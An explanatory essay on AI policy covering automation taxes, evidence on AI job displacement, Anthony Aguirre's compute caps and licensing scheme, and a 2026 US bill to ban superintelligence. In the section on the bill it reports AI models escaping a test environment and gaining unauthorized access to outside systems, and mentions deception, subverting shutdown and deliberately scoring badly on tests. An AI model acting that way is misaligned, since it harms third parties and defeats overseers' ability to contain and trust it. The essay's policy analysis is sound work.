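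In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied the kind of wage gap used in the example. They point out that firms save most by automating jobs that pay well above what the workers could earn elsewhere, but society gains least from automating those jobs. They estimate that this effect cancelled out 60 to 90 per cent of the productivity gains from automation in the United States between 1980 and 2016. The estimate relies on separating wage premiums from skill differences that do not appear in the data, so the true share could be much smaller.

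Taxes on wages create a similar gap, because they make a worker cost the firm more than she takes home. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 per cent, but equipment and software at about 5 per cent by the late 2010s. In their model, the best rates would be about 18 per cent on labour and 27 per cent on capital, and moving to them would raise employment by about 4 per cent. A separate tax on automation would be useful only if the government could not change the other taxes. Congress has since moved in the opposite direction, with a 2025 law that permanently allows companies to deduct the full cost of most new equipment immediately.

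*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), by Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, supports a much smaller charge. Their model has competitive labour markets, so nobody earns a premium of the kind in the example. The government can tax income, but it cannot identify who lost out to a robot. Robots widen the gap between high and low wages, and a tax on robots narrows it slightly, so the government needs to redistribute less through the income tax. They calculated that the best tax was between 1 and 3.7 per cent of a robot's value, using estimates of how industrial robots had affected American wages. They also found that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality is rising. In their model, better technology is always welcome if the government sets its taxes well, so the model does not support a ban.

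Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles (2022) argue for a temporary tax on robots in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* They assume that people choose an occupation when young and cannot change it later. When robots become cheap, older workers in routine jobs are stuck, while younger people can train for other work. The best tax in their model starts at about 5 per cent, falls to about 2 per cent in the second decade, and ends once those workers have retired. This fits the cropper of 1812, who bore the losses while his grandchildren gained. But the tax can expire only because robots in the model never become able to do the non-routine jobs that young people move into, and general AI might do those jobs too.

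In *Inefficient Automation* (2022), Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi model an economy in which displaced workers take a long time to find new work and can borrow little while they look. Firms automate according to their long-run profits and ignore workers' more immediate need for money, so automation happens too fast. The government would have reason to slow it even if it did not care about inequality. They put the gain in welfare at about 4 per cent, and find that slowing automation still helps when the government provides generous social insurance.

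These models support modest or temporary charges, but none supports a permanent ban. The $10 charge in the example is 37 per cent of the expensive machine's price, about ten times Costinot and Werning's highest figure. The charge is so high mainly because the example assumes a worker with an unusually large amount to lose. The right rate for AI is unknown, because these economists fitted their models mostly to industrial robots, older software and routine jobs.

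### The case against a charge

Many critics doubt that anyone can measure the job losses the tax is meant to fall on. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told National Law Review that most AI tools make workers more productive instead of replacing them outright, so employers cannot say reliably when AI has caused a job loss. If a company gives its accountants an AI tool, loses a client and then dismisses ten of them, there may be no true answer to how many of the ten were displaced by AI. Kertai was criticizing the reporting bill, but his objection applies more strongly to a tax, because the amount a company owed would depend on the answer.

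Counting the jobs lost at companies that automate can also miss the jobs lost at their competitors. Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka studied Spanish manufacturers in *Robots and Firms* (2021) and found that those that adopted robots increased employment by about 10 per cent on average, while competitors that did not adopt them lost jobs. New York's surcharge would have taxed neither group, since the robot users were hiring and the other firms were laying people off because they had lost customers. A new company that relies on AI from the start would not pay the surcharge either, because it has no workers to displace, so the charge would fall on established companies that had given people jobs.

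The Daily Economy adds that automation often creates jobs nobody predicted. In the early 1980s many people expected cash machines to eliminate bank tellers, but banks went on to employ more tellers. A permit agency might have blocked the machines to prevent job losses that didn't follow. This is a good argument against asking officials to predict the effects of each machine. It's less reassuring about the workers, because teller jobs have declined since about 2010 as customers moved to online banking.

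The same article warns that companies would move offshore. A company would find it hard to escape New York's surcharge by moving an office, because the state taxes corporations on the share of their sales made to customers in New York. It could still move jobs by hiring in another country, or use contractors, who may not count as employees when it later replaces them with software. The impact assessment would be easier to avoid, since it applies only to businesses "resident in the state".

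Robert Atkinson, who led Kertai's think tank, argued that governments should not discourage investment in machinery when productivity growth is already too slow. In the worked example, a charge of $25 instead of $10 would block the cheap machine as well as the expensive one. Officials would have to guess the right figure for thousands of jobs, while companies lobbied for exemptions and for charges on their competitors. The farm technology exemption in Hinchey's bill suggests how such exemptions might arise. The bill doesn't explain why a displaced farm worker needs less protection than a displaced clerk, and Hinchey chairs the state senate's agriculture committee.

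A charge can also protect people who already hold good jobs at everyone else's expense. The worker in the example keeps her extra $10 an hour, and somebody pays for it, perhaps customers who earn less than she does. New York has gone further in its own offices. Its LOADinG Act, passed in 2024, forbids public employers to use automated systems to displace employees. The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* reports that later amendments extended this protection from state agencies to schools, counties, cities and nearly every other public employer, while the legislature repealed the act's rules on accountability before they took effect. A public employer may not hand an existing duty to a machine even if nobody loses a job or any pay. The institute, which favours free markets, predicts slower services and higher costs. Public employees might reply that a government has obligations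 besides efficiency, including to its own staff.

Bloomberg Government reported in 2025 that bills in New Jersey would instead reward companies that hire workers displaced by automation. Such a subsidy shortens the time people spend out of work without anyone having to decide which machines are harmful, though someone still has to decide which workers count as displaced. Unlike a charge on automation, which raises revenue, the subsidy costs the state money.

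### Is AI displacing workers?

A charge is worthwhile only if AI is displacing people, and the evidence for that conflicts. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 per cent of the total, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that insurers and makers of consumer products, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI.

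Some large employers have said that AI reduced their workforces. National Law Review reports that Oracle's workforce fell by about 21,000 in a year, and that the company told regulators its use of AI across the business had reduced its workforce and might reduce it further. Block, a payments company, went from about 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, attributed the cut to AI.

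Counts of layoffs attributed to AI rely on employers' own explanations, which vary with the audience. Since 2025 New York has required companies to disclose on their layoff notices whether automation was a cause. Bloomberg Government reported that no company had cited automation by October of that year. Challenger told the same outlet that companies had feared a public backlash, but that executives were becoming more willing to credit AI to justify their spending on it to shareholders. His count for 2025 stood at about 17,000 at the end of September and more than tripled in the next two months. Displacement is very unlikely to have grown that fast, so a few large announcements probably account for most of the jump.

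Gallup found in June 2026 that only 1 per cent of people who had been laid off named AI as the main reason, though they may not know why their employer reorganized. Challenger's figure of 142,393 over eleven months is consistent with this. US employers dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, mostly without any announcement, so Challenger's figure is also less than 1 per cent of the total.

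Surveys of employers suggest that most of the effect is still to come. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues asked almost 6,000 executives in four countries about their own companies. More than 80 per cent reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three. These forecasts may be wrong, but executives have less reason to exaggerate in an anonymous survey than in a letter to shareholders.

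Studies of actual employment disagree mainly about young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) used payroll records covering millions of Americans and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. The comparison adjusts for problems that affect a whole company, but other changes, such as higher interest rates and a drop in hiring after the pandemic technology boom, could have hurt the same young workers.

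Other researchers found little or no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records, and ruled out average effects larger than about 2 per cent on earnings or hours. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing much faster than during earlier waves of technology. Both studies measure averages across all ages, so they could miss a large effect on a small group. Danish employers may also behave differently from American ones, and these results predate much more capable AI systems.

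The results of *Labor market impacts of AI*, by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory (2026) of the AI company Anthropic, fall in between. Unemployment had not risen systematically in the occupations where people used AI most, but there were tentative signs that employers had slowed their hiring of young people in those jobs. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the answer, although the hiring result agrees with the evidence less favorable to AI.

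If AI is displacing anyone on a large scale so far, it is probably young people whom employers never hired. New York's surcharge would not have covered them, because it applied only to dismissals and reduced hours. It might even have made matters worse for young people, since a company that expected to automate a job within a few years could avoid the tax by never filling it. The reporting bill that replaced the surcharge would at least record the positions that companies leave empty because of AI.

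## Anthony Aguirre's proposal to cap computation and build only limited AI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to forbid the most powerful AI systems before anyone trains them, whereas New York's bills would let a company build any system it liked and pay for some of the consequences. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) expands his earlier essay, *Close the Gates*, into a detailed scheme of caps, liability rules and licences.

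### Earlier calls to stop

In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller reaches a country whose officials confiscate his watch. Centuries earlier, a professor had persuaded the Erewhonians that machines were evolving much faster than people and would eventually supplant them. They destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years and banned further invention. They settled on 271 years after a long argument over a type of mangle popular with washerwomen, and the cutoff was just early enough to include it. The professor feared how quickly machines were becoming something different, rather than the machines of his own day, and Aguirre has the same worry.

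Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. According to a press report republished by IATP, an agricultural policy institute, he cited the US government's decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. That precedent is mixed, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that these technologies were inevitable, and called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead.

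*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed proposals ranging from ignoring the problem to outlawing AGI. A ban needs some way to detect forbidden projects. Joy wanted scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics as part of the answer, whereas Aguirre relies mainly on controlling chips, which are harder to hide than knowledge.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

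Aguirre defines full AGI more strictly than most people, as a system that performs essentially all cognitive tasks at or above the level of top human experts. He breaks it down into autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, outperforms experts at a single task. GPT-4 has generality but lacks autonomy and intelligence in this sense.

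Aguirre objects to combining all three properties in one system, which so far only people have. Such a system could replace a whole worker, while a tool takes over only part of the job. He also thinks people would lose control of it. He asks readers to imagine running a company where everyone else works a hundred times faster than they do, so the staff finish about five months' work in one of the boss's days. He thinks superintelligence would be worse, and compares a person controlling it to a fern controlling General Motors.

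Aguirre supports this with the law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems. It holds, roughly, that a controller needs as many possible responses as the thing it controls has ways to vary. This support is weaker than it looks, because a controller only has to counter whatever changes the outcome it controls. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking every molecule of air. People might likewise control the few outcomes they care about without following everything a system does. But a superintelligent system, unlike air, might look for ways around its controls. The argument therefore depends on whether the system's aims would conflict with its owners', which can't be determined from the law.

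Some of his other objections apply even to a perfectly obedient system. Its owner could gain enormous power over everyone else, and a rival government might go to war to prevent that. The proposal's website, *We must not build AI to replace humans*, announces a later essay, *Control Inversion*, on why superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it".

### Licences and liability

Aguirre would regulate systems more strictly the more of the three properties they have. Most of the licences depend on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough.

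| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one, such as GPT-4 or AlphaFold | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a low risk of major harm, and an off-switch that nobody can remove |
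| Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre's proposal combines a permit scheme for AGI with a moratorium on anything above the caps, though he writes of closing the gates to AGI. The moratorium would last until countries agreed to lift it. In practice, developers might be unable to get a permit, because he wants them to give a numerical probability of failure and justify it, ideally with a mathematical proof that, for instance, a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can prove such things today for short programs and simple properties, but not for a large neural network.

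Licensing would take years to set up, so he wants legislatures to change the liability rules first. The developer of a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, even if the developer had been careful. The law already holds people who use explosives or keep wild animals to this standard. Victims could recover the full amount from any company involved, and executives could face criminal charges for the most serious negligence or misconduct. A developer could return to ordinary liability, which requires proof of fault, by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or used at most a tenth of the compute allowed under the caps.

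This gives companies a financial reason to build limited systems. It would do little to stop a developer who believes its AGI is safe, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong tool for preventing harm on that scale. He would also let judges halt dangerous projects, and he relies on the caps as a last resort.

### The two caps

One cap limits training compute to 10^27 operations. The other limits how fast a system may run, to 10^20 operations per second. A speed limit matters because a model trained within the first cap could still become dangerous if its owner ran it thousands of times faster than people think. The numbers changed considerably between the two essays:

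| | *Close the Gates* | *Keep the Future Human* |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| Running cap, per second | 10^16 | 10^20 |
| Registration of training runs | Above 10^25 | Above 10^25 |
| Stricter checks on chip clusters, per second | From 10^16 | From 10^18 |

The running cap rose from the speed of about ten H100 chips to that of about 100,000, at the peak speed the European Commission assumes for that chip. No model had reached the new training cap when Aguirre published it, so no developer would have had to withdraw a model. The margin was shrinking by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or about half the cap.

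*Close the Gates* relied on the caps to prevent superhuman general-purpose AI. The later essay, *Keep the Future Human*, concedes that a cap is a crude tool that would probably not stop a dangerous AGI unless it were set quite low. It therefore uses caps mainly to prevent superintelligence, and relies on liability and licences to deal with AGI.

Aguirre's method of counting computation closes some loopholes. If a developer uses a large model to teach a smaller one, the small model's total includes the computation used to train the large one. The total also includes computation used to prepare data and to produce every AI output that contributed, traced back to the point where a person significantly changed the material. This rule would be hard to apply to text from the web, much of which people now write with AI. A developer could not say which models had contributed to billions of pages,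 or how much someone had edited each page.

He would enforce the caps through security features built into the chips. A chip in a large cluster would run only for a limited time before it needed fresh permission from a "governor", initially perhaps the manufacturer. The governor could also check a chip's location by timing its replies. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a chip that answers a message within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres. The scheme would need only a few companies to cooperate, since one firm makes the machines needed to etch advanced chips and another manufactures most of the chips.

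The US government would begin by asking companies to stop training runs above the cap. It would warn other countries that it might lift the pause if they refused to do the same. Registration and chip controls would follow within about a year, followed by an agreement with China and other chip-making countries. An international agency would eventually issue the permissions, and could lower the cap as training methods improved or raise it if developers could guarantee safety. Aguirre acknowledges that governments would gain a lot of control over how people use computing power, and expects objections about surveillance.

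### Can limited tools deliver most of the benefits?

Aguirre calls the systems he would allow "Tool AI" and argues that they could provide almost everything people want from AI. His best example is AlphaFold, which won its developers a Nobel Prize but used only about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. He also quotes Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, who thought models of GPT-4's size could drive 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". The essay gives no calculation to support Webb's impression.

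AlphaFold had unusual advantages. Biologists had spent decades measuring the shapes of about 170,000 proteins, which gave DeepMind a large set of right answers and an exact way to score each guess. Many problems in medicine and engineering have neither. Aguirre himself mentions driving as a harder case, because a car needs broad knowledge of the world to be reliable enough, even though the task looks narrow. He suggests that developers could devote half of a compute budget to general training and half to a particular field. That might work well in many sciences, but such a system would be much closer to AGI than AlphaFold is.

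AGI would have less of an advantage over tools where progress depends on more than thinking. A new drug needs years of clinical trials whoever designs it, so a brilliant machine would shorten only part of the process. But tools would save much less labour than AGI. Aguirre thinks companies are pursuing AGI largely to replace workers and capture a share of the world's $100 trillion annual output, and a tool that leaves every important decision to a person cannot do that. He regards this as an advantage, citing modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and colleagues in which automation raises wages up to a point, after which they collapse. Even so, he expects tools to displace a great many workers, and thinks governments will probably need to provide some form of universal income.

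He admits that cures for diseases would arrive later without AGI, and that this is a real drawback, but argues that almost everyone could still enjoy them once someone found a safe way to build it. However, about 60 million people die every year, and some of them might have lived if AGI had come sooner. If a year's delay reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million of today's 8 billion people on average, more than die in a year from all causes. If it reduced the chance by only a tenth as much, it would save 8 million, and could lead to more deaths than it prevented. Counting future generations too would make the case for caution much stronger. Supporters and opponents of a cap disagree mostly about how dangerous AGI is and whether a delay would make it safer.

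### Why tools become agents

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, while a tool gives information or advice for a person to act on. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose out to agents. A company that uses a tool has to wait for someone to read the advice, so a company that lets its system act will be faster and have lower costs. Agents should also become more capable, because they can choose what to look up, which experiments to try and how long to think, and then learn from the results. On this view, a rule that allowed only tools would forbid the most profitable and intelligent systems, and companies would keep trying to get around it.

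In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, accepted that people would use agents for some tasks but saw no need for a single general agent. He argued that customers want particular jobs done within a budget and a deadline, and that a large collection of specialized services could do them all, including developing new services. Aguirre favours designs of this kind because people can inspect the parts and how they fit together. He concedes that they may take more engineering than one giant network, but hopes that compute caps would make them the more practical choice.

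Gwern's predictions have mostly come true. In early 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser for its user, and Deep Research, which searches through many steps before writing a report. Aguirre notes that AI companies were already calling 2025 the "year of the agent". Developers also trained the new reasoning models partly by trial and error, rewarding them for correct results, which is close to the kind of learning Gwern expected to prevail.

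Agents can improve suddenly because errors compound over a long task. Aguirre calculates that a system must get each step right 97 per cent of the time to finish a 20-step task about half the time. At 99 per cent per step, it would finish about 82 per cent of the time. A small gain in reliability can therefore turn an assistant that needs constant checking into one that people let work unsupervised.

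By February 2026 people were leaving AI agents to work alone for days. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 copies of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Carlini designed the tests and the working environment. In two weeks, using just under $20,000 of computing, the agents produced about 100,000 lines of code that could compile the core of the Linux operating system. This was Anthropic's own demonstration, and compiler writing has unusually good automatic tests, so agents might do much worse at running a business or treating a patient.

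Drexler was partly right, since Carlini's agents had one defined job and a budget. But all 16 agents were copies of a single general model, which could also have drafted contracts or planned a chemistry experiment. Their limits came from the assignment, which a user can change by writing one sentence.

This makes Aguirre's licensing rules much stricter than they first appear. He counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone could "easily" make it carry out long tasks without supervision. Often this takes only a short program that feeds a model's output back to it and runs the commands it writes. Almost any general model with expert ability could therefore fall into the category meant for AGI, including some that companies already sell. Aguirre recognizes the difficulty and suggests training models with a limited ability to plan or building "oracles" that avoid questions about how to act.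 Both would be less useful to customers, so the law would have to keep companies from abandoning them.

### Reasoning at run time

Training compute is a reasonable guide to ability if a model answers immediately. Since late 2024, developers have also improved results by letting a model work through a problem at length before it answers. Aguirre gives scores on a set of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts average 70 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 56 per cent, while its reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 78 and 88 per cent. OpenAI has not published the training compute of these models, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from reasoning.

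The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough detail for a clearer comparison. It built its reasoning model R1 by further training an existing model, V3, whose main training took about 3 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula. On a set of difficult school mathematics competition problems, V3 solved 39 per cent and R1 solved 80 per cent, about the same as o1. DeepSeek put the cost of the extra training at $294,000, compared with roughly $6 million for V3. The total computation was still only about a three-hundredth of Aguirre's cap.

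In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs to play the board game Hex and found that a program trained with a tenth as much compute as another could play equally well if it used about 15 times as much compute while playing. If language models followed the same rule, a developer who had reached the training cap could keep improving results by buying more chips to run the model.

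The cap on running speed is supposed to prevent this, but the 2025 version is loose. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10^15 operations per second to match the speed of human thought. The original cap of 10^16 would have allowed about three times that speed, which on Jones's rule is equivalent to less than a threefold increase in training. The new cap allows about 30,000 times that speed, equivalent to more than a thousandfold increase in training. Language models probably gain less, because longer reasoning helps most with mathematics and code, where a model can check its work, and it cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

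Reasoning models probably explain why the running cap rose so much. Aguirre estimates that o3 used between 10^21 and 10^22 operations on each question in a test of abstract puzzles that people solve in 10 to 100 seconds. At the old limit, each question would have taken between one and twelve days. The new limit cuts that to 10 to 100 seconds, the same as a person. ARC Prize, which runs the test, estimated that o3's result cost about $4,500 per question, but a year later a newer OpenAI model did slightly better for less than $12. If computation fell as much as price, the cap would now allow a similar system to run hundreds of times faster than a person.

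The speed limit is harder to apply to a group of agents. By Aguirre's definition, agents that use each other's output count as one system, so an inspector would need to know which copies of a model were exchanging messages. The count also stops wherever a person makes a significant change, so a company could stay within the limit by having employees edit what passed between two groups of agents. Aguirre might welcome that if the employees exercised real judgement, but people who approve a machine's work under time pressure often don't exercise it.

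A supporter of caps could answer that a cap doesn't have to track ability closely if it is low enough to keep every system below the danger level. The training cap would then have to be well below 10^27 to allow for whatever developers later gain from reasoning, and it would also block many large but harmless models. Aguirre accepts that compute may eventually become largely irrelevant, leaving regulators to judge systems directly by their abilities and risks. His licensing rules already do this, but regulators can measure a model's abilities properly only once it exists.

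## The US bill to ban superintelligence

Aguirre's caps would prohibit AI systems based on how much computation they use, whereas the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit them based on what they can do. The bill would use computation only to decide which projects must pause while the government writes safety rules. Unlike a fixed cap, a ban based on ability doesn't become looser as training methods improve. But it requires someone to decide whether a machine is more intelligent than people, and under this bill that could be a jury in a criminal trial.

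### Public appeals and the incidents of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the companies carried on. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it proposed no restriction. In October 2025 the institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies most modern AI. Congressman Brad Sherman's office shared their fears but, in its page *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, recalled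 the failed six-month pause and thought any future one unlikely.

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His bill is stricter than the 2025 statement, which asked for a moratorium with conditions for ending it. The bill's prohibition on superintelligence has no such conditions.

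The sponsors point to several incidents that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026, which are listed in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and were later found to have accessed four other services. Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during tests. A Meta model hacked another company after a configuration mistake gave it internet access. The sponsors infer that companies unable to contain today's models should not build much stronger ones. However, none of these systems was superintelligent, and at least the Meta incident might have been avoided with a more careful test setup. The incidents support stricter rules on testing as much as they support a ban.

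### How the definition changed

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 with a short summary, and introduced it on 23 September. The definition of superintelligence became narrower in between:

| Document | Ability compared with people | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Early summary | Matches or exceeds theirs, or could with easy modification | "A broad range of domains or tasks" |
| Bill as introduced | Exceeds theirs | Most domains or tasks |
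| 2025 public statement | Significantly exceeds that of all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks |

This section takes the wording of the introduced bill from *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), an account based on the bill's text. The ban described in Sanders and Casar's early summary would have covered AGI, because it included systems that only matched people. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day they announced the bill, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Prosecutors could have cited his statement as evidence that Astra was illegal under the early definition. The later definition does not count a system that only matches people as superintelligent.

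The sponsors' second press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, also omits the phrase about easy modification. That phrase would have stopped developers from selling a slightly weakened system that customers could restore to full strength. It would also have made the ban much broader, as the word "easily" does in Aguirre's licensing rules.

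The definition does not specify which humans a system has to beat. A model that outscored the average adult in law, medicine, history and programming might already qualify, but if it had to beat the best specialist in each field, it might not qualify for years. The 2025 statement settled this by referring to all humans, but under that wording a developer could defend an extremely capable system by finding one person who was better at something.

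Counting domains is just as awkward. Suppose a court lists 20 kinds of mental work and finds that a system beats people at nine of them, including programming. The system is legal, because nine is less than half of 20. If the prosecution's expert then splits programming into four skills and the system beats people at all four, it wins at 12 of 23 and is illegal, though the system itself hasn't changed. A statute could avoid this by naming a set of tests, but developers could then train their systems to do badly on those tests, and the tests would soon be out of date.

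The other half of the definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It doesn't require broad abilities, so a narrow system that could design and release a deadly enough virus would count. This part is closer to what the sponsors fear, but it's also harder to test because nobody can safely let a system try.

President Trump has made the term "superintelligence" more confusing. He told the UN General Assembly in September that his administration would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents because "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A court would still apply the statute's definition, whatever other documents called AI. But voters may hear that Congress wants to ban "super intelligence" while federal agencies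 use the same term for ordinary software such as spam filters.

### The banned precursor traits

The bill also bans some systems that fall short of superintelligence, based on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. In a critical article for the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, Del Schlangen writes that the bill lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

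The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one of these traits. The ban covers deployment inside a company as well as sales to the public. This matters because developers often use a new model in their own research before they release it, and rules that apply only at release would miss this period. The ban on possession could matter even more. If an open-weight model displayed a banned trait, everyone who had downloaded it would be breaking the law, including people who had forgotten they had it.

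Schlangen argues that the ban would cover AI already in use. His best evidence is the sponsors' claim, in their release, that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. He also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Schlangen concedes that people could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also bans any system that can "automate" the process to any degree.

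His reading is plausible, but a press release does not determine a statute's meaning. "Automate the process" could mean doing some of the work of AI research, which any coding assistant does, or doing all of it without people. Casar seems to mean the second, since the release describes the banned ability as "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". On that reading, a model that writes code for a human researcher would be legal unless it greatly accelerated the research.

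The trait of deceiving humans is harder to interpret narrowly. Pluribus, a program that could only play poker, beat professional players in 2019, partly by deceiving them with bluffs. A judge might exclude it because bluffing at cards could not lead to superintelligence, but would then have to decide which kinds of deception could. Many chatbots can also mislead people to some extent if a user tells them to play a character.

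The sponsors have not rejected the idea that the bill would affect some current systems. Casar promised that it would "immediately halt" certain dangerous capabilities, which suggests that some systems already have them. He also told reporters that it would not pause all AI, and said he was excited about medical breakthroughs. A model with a banned trait would not necessarily have to be destroyed. Under the early summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the agency could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

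But removing an ability is difficult. Developers mostly train a model to refuse dangerous requests, while the knowledge stays in its weights, and users keep finding prompts that bring it out. Many chatbots that refuse such requests would comply with the bill if a system "displays" a trait only when it does so in ordinary use, but far fewer would if a determined attacker's results also count. Anyone with modest resources can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, so its developer could comply on the day of release and have no control over what happened afterwards.

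### What the pause would stop

The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The EU imposes extra duties on developers of such systems but lets them continue, whereas the American bill would make them stop.

Many existing models are above this level. Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or about 3.8 × 10^25, operations. The table compares it with three other models, using Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 and the formula for DeepSeek V3:

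| Model | Year of release | Training operations | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | Yes, by a factor of 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes, by a factor of 4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2024 | 3 × 10^24 | No |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes, by a factor of 50 |

By mid-2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models above the threshold. Under the European Commission's assumptions about the H100 chip, a company with 100,000 H100s could reach it in about two and a third days. The pause would therefore affect far more than the few most advanced projects. It would not affect a specialized system such as AlphaFold, which took far less computation to train than GPT-4.

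Yet rules based on training compute would miss some very capable models, such as DeepSeek's R1, which matched o1 at mathematics after extra training on top of V3 that used little compute. During the pause, American companies would have a strong incentive to look for more improvements of this kind. The ban on precursor traits might cover the resulting models, since it doesn't depend on training compute.

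The bill would immediately halt training runs above the threshold and bar new ones. Existing chatbots would not automatically disappear, Tom's Guide explains, so a company could probably keep selling a finished model that displayed no banned trait. It's less clear whether the company could keep training that model. If further training counts as development, retraining would be illegal, and a developer who discovered that its chatbot gave dangerous advice might have to withdraw it or leave the fault in place. An exception for safety fixes would help, but the techniques that make a model safer often make it more useful too.

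Stan reports that the pause would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a much smaller agency, in July 2010. It opened a year later and issued its main rules on mortgage lending in January 2013. Few government departments are ever fully staffed. The president, who would nominate the new department's head, could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or shorten it by quickly filling them with people who would write weak rules.

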